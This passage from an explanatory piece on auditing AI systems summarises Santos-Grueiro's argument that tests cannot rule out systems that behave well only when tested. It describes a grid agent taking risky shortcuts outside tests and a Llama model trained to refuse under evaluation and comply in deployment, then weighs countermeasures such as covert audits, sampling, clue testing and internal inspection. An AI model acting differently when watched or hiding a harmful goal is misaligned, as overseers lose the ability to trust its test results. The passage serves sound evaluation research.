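3. There are two hypotheses about the system that predict the same behaviour in all the observed situations and different behaviour elsewhere.

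In the proof, the probability of any test record depends on the situations the evaluator presents, the signals the system receives and the system's choices given both. The two hypotheses make the same predictions about the choices, so every possible record has the same probability under both, and no test based on these records can tell them apart.

The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, so the argument matters in practice only if real systems may have such hidden differences. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional rather than a universal impossibility, and offers two demonstrations that such systems can exist.

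The first is a simulated agent that crosses a grid with deadly lava tiles. In the tests, guardrails always mark the safe path, but in ordinary use they are present only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, they failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time, respectively. In ordinary use, they failed 0.024% and 48.4% of the time.

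The second is a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which Santos-Grueiro trained to output "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced deployment. It did so every time on new prompts. When he reworded the announcements, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It output "refuse" in 458 of the 1,440 cases meant as evaluation and in 501 of the 1,440 meant as deployment. The model had learned to react to particular wording and could not recognise tests in general. The experiment shows that a developer can train this behaviour on purpose, but it doesn't show that the behaviour arises in ordinary training.

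How much the objection matters depends on what the auditor rejects. If the assistant reveals personal data in tests, the auditor can still reject the claim that, in every situation, it protects the data with a probability of at least 90%, because good behaviour in tests would only have hidden the problem. Rejecting a harmful goal is much less reliable, because a system with that goal may have a reason to hide it. The auditor can add the hypothesis "seeks the highest commission, but books the cheapest flight in tests" to the list, but test bookings could not distinguish it from "lowest fare".

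### Replies to the objection

Santos-Grueiro reports that about 1,500 examples and a standard training method were enough to teach Llama separate rules for tests and ordinary use, and offers this as an answer to the objection that systems are unlikely to learn such rules because training favours simple behaviour. But those examples directly rewarded behaving differently in tests. It is still unknown how likely a system is to learn separate rules without such examples, and the answer may differ for more capable models.

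Auditors can also make tests harder to recognise. The 2024 preprint of *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter and colleagues) describes a regulator who poses as an ordinary customer. An auditor could also draw a random sample of real customer bookings, so that the tested situations are ordinary. Sampling works best for common situations. If vendors rarely ask for personal data, the auditor may need a very large sample or have to stage requests that the assistant could recognise as tests.

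Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between tests and ordinary use by at most √(2I). Here I is the mutual information between the setting and everything the system observes, which measures how much the system can learn about whether it is being tested. Suppose half of all interactions are tests and the only clue is a yes-or-no signal that is right 60% of the time. Then I is 0.020 and the bound is 20 percentage points, so an assistant that protects personal data in 95% of tests would do so in at least 75% of ordinary interactions. If a clue always reveals whether the interaction is a test, I is 0.69 and the bound is above 100%, so it places no limit on the difference.

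The auditor can't measure I directly. They can train a classifier to tell tests from ordinary use, but even if the classifier can't distinguish them, the system may detect clues that it missed.

The auditor can also test whether a suspected clue matters. They could send the assistant the same booking requests with and without the clue, such as an obviously invented customer name, and apply the test by Richter and colleagues with ε = 0. The null hypothesis is then that the clue makes no difference. For Llama's two exact announcements, the responses differ so much that the e-value could reach 20 in as few as five prompts once the network has learned the difference. For a list of suspected clues, the auditor could use e-BH. This application is not from the published work, and it covers only the clues somebody thought to test. Subtle effects may take hundreds of prompts to detect.

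Santos-Grueiro proposes looking inside the system as well, because two hypotheses that predict the same choices may still predict different internal activity. He doesn't claim that current tools are good enough for firm guarantees. Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the planned moves from their agent's internal activity, which suggests that such evidence is sometimes available. To turn this evidence into an e-value, the auditor would need the probability of each pattern of activity if the system has the goal in question, and a model of its choices doesn't provide that.
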